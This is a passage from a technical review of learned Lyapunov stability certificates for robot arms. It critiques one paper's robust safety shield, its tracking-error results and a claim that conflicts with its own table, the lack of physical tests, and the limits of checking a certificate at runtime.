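Cirrincione and Fagiolini assume that the arm follows the rigid-body equations, so the effect of a torque on its motion is known. A neural network estimates the rest, such as friction. The robust version of their shield makes the Lyapunov function V fall faster by Gε, where ε bounds the network's error. They conservatively estimate G at 600, but the robust version in their experiment used a margin of 0.5, which at that G would cover an error of only 0.0008. They acknowledge that they calibrate these constants empirically, and that training measures the average error whereas the theorem depends on the largest.

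Their theorem guarantees exponential convergence with the margin in place, but this cannot hold all the way to the equilibrium, where the gradient of V is zero and no torque can produce the extra decrease in V that the margin requires. For the system dx/dt = u with V = x² and a margin of 0.05, the shield would have to command a speed of 2.5 at x = 0.01 and 25 at x = 0.001.

A related problem appeared in experiments on a two-joint arm. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error in radians, first for the Slotine–Li controller alone and then for the learned system. The high-friction setting multiplies the friction coefficients by five.

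| Payload (kg) | Normal friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 / 22.1 | 0.465 / 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 / 3.60 | 0.400 / 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 / 0.194 | 0.405 / 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 / 0.491 | 0.450 / 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 / 0.637 | 0.467 / 0.650 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 / 0.879 | 0.646 / 0.861 |

Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the error of 22.1 to states where the gradient of V is close to zero and the shield turns a small violation into a large torque. The learned system beat the standard controller in only 3 of the 16 combinations they tested, all at 0.4 or 0.6 kg, although they trained it with payloads from 0 to 1.5 kg. (Their text also claims a 32% improvement at 0.2 kg with high friction, where their own table shows more than twice the standard controller's error.)

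In a separate comparison at 0.4 kg, the shield without a margin reduced the error by 41% with normal friction and 24% with high friction. With the margin, the error was higher than the standard controller's, by 6% and 13% respectively. The robustness theorem therefore does not cover the version that performed well. On a simulated seven-joint arm, where the baseline controller knew the exact equations, the learned system's error was 0.165, compared with the baseline's 0.162. The shield intervened on 36% of the steps.

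### What has happened on physical machines?

Chang, Yang, Li, Zhou and Hu, each with colleagues, tested their neural certificates in simulation, as did Cirrincione and Fagiolini. Some reinforcement learning methods ran on real robots, but those trials did not test a neural certificate of stability. Chow and colleagues limited the expected collisions of a Fetch robot, and *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* trained real robots with a Lyapunov function supplied by its designers.

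The experiments on neural certificates therefore do not measure how reliably a learned V decreases on a real machine, or how much of its certified region is safe in practice. A test could start the machine from many states in the region, including some near the edge, and calculate V from the sensor readings along each trajectory. The difference between the measured velocity and the model's would also give a direct estimate of ε at the states the machine visited.

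### Can a machine check its own certificate while it runs?

A sceptic can object that these methods only move the modelling problem into their assumptions. Zhou and colleagues need K_f, Tacchi and colleagues need M, Hu and colleagues need a complete list of functions, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini need a bound on their network's error. No finite data set can prove any of these assumptions, and if one is false, the real robot may be unstable even though the proof is valid.

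A designer can choose a generous margin and then have a computer calculate V from each new measurement while the system runs. If V falls more slowly than the proof requires, one of the proof's assumptions is wrong, and the machine can switch to a backup controller or shut down. This check doesn't use a model of the dynamics, so it can detect errors the designer didn't anticipate.

Sensor error limits how quickly a fall in V can be detected. Suppose each reading of the state may be off by up to 0.001 and G, the bound on the slope of V, is 2. Each value of V may then be off by up to 0.002, and the difference between two values by up to 0.004. If V should fall by 0.05 per second, the expected fall exceeds the possible measurement error only after 0.08 seconds. Close to the equilibrium, V falls more slowly, so detection takes longer.

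An alarm can also come too late. The earlier system diverges beyond 1, though its faulty model predicted convergence from everywhere. If it starts at 1.1, V rises immediately and the check detects the problem. But the state is moving outward at a speed of 0.23, so a backup controller that can push with at most 0.2 cannot bring it back. From 1.05 the outward speed is only 0.11, and the same backup would succeed. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's shield avoids the delay by acting before the torque reaches the motors, but it has to predict the change in V with the same model that may be wrong.

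A check during operation covers only the states the machine visits. If a robot runs for a year near its equilibrium without an alarm, that is almost no evidence about the edge of its certified region. The check also depends on accurate sensors. If a position sensor reads 0.1 too low, the controller brings the reading to zero and the calculated V falls as it should, but the machine comes to rest 0.1 away from its target.
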